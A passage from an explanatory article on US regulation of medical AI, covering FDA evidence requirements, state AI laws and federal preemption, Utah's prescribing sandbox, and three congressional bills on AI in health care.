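But the law also affects how much evidence exists. Hospitals and companies rarely run expensive trials unless they have to, and the 510(k) route often doesn't require them. The FDA's uncertainty about generative AI has a similar effect. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many are sticking to administrative and other tools outside device regulation until the FDA makes its expectations clear, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Until then, those companies won't produce much evidence about riskier clinical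 uses. Anderson is probably right that evidence is scarcer than rules, but a rule that makes lighter regulation depend on evidence may be the best way to get more of it.

### State laws and federal preemption

Sandboxes are spreading at the state level partly because federal regulation has stalled, so it matters whether Congress or the president can override, or preempt, state AI laws. After Congress dropped two attempts to do so, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that Shachar and colleagues say "purports to undo most state legislation" on AI. A president can't cancel a state law by order. The administration can challenge a law in court or attach conditions to federal money, but it needs a federal statute or a valid regulation to preempt state law.

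The main argument for preemption is the AAMC's complaint that rules differ from state to state. Mayo, for example, has campuses in Minnesota, Arizona and Florida, and may have to run the same model under three sets of rules.

The case against blocking state AI laws is stronger for hospital-built models than for most AI. Shachar and colleagues note that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects patients. If Congress blocked state laws without setting federal rules, many models would have no AI-specific rules. Patients might also lose useful protections, such as California's requirement that clinics tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health. State experiments can also show which rules work, but only if states publish what they find.

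A federal moratorium on state AI laws is less likely to block Utah's sandbox than to block stricter state laws. The ten-year moratorium that Congress dropped made an exception for state laws that mainly remove barriers to AI. A similar moratorium could therefore leave in place a state law that lets AI prescribe while blocking one that restricts it.

Gottlieb's plan would raise the issue of state regulation again. Federal device law has a preemption clause that limits what states can require of devices. If Congress took hospital-built models out of the device category, the clause would no longer cover them and states would be freer to regulate them. Congress would have to decide whether to allow this. It could set a federal minimum for testing and reporting and let states add to it, which would keep some of the differences that hospitals complain about but wouldn't leave patients with less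 protection than they have now.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027 each overlap with part of this debate, but none would create special rules for AI models built in academic medical centers. Members introduce thousands of bills in each Congress, so a closer match may exist.

Representative Dunn's bill on laboratory tests has the most similar structure, because it would regulate products that an institution makes for its own use, but not as devices. It would need extensive rewriting to cover AI, starting with a requirement to test each model on local patients and keep testing it.

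Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers ask the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, and developers could renew it for up to ten years in total. A hospital could in principle apply for relief from device rules. But the bill covers AI in every industry, and a temporary waiver renewed for the full ten years could outlast several generations of a model.

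Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state permits this and the FDA has authorized the system. The bill would give Utah's experiment a basis in federal law, but it would also keep FDA review for the kind of tool that Gottlieb's plan might let an academic center build and use without that review.
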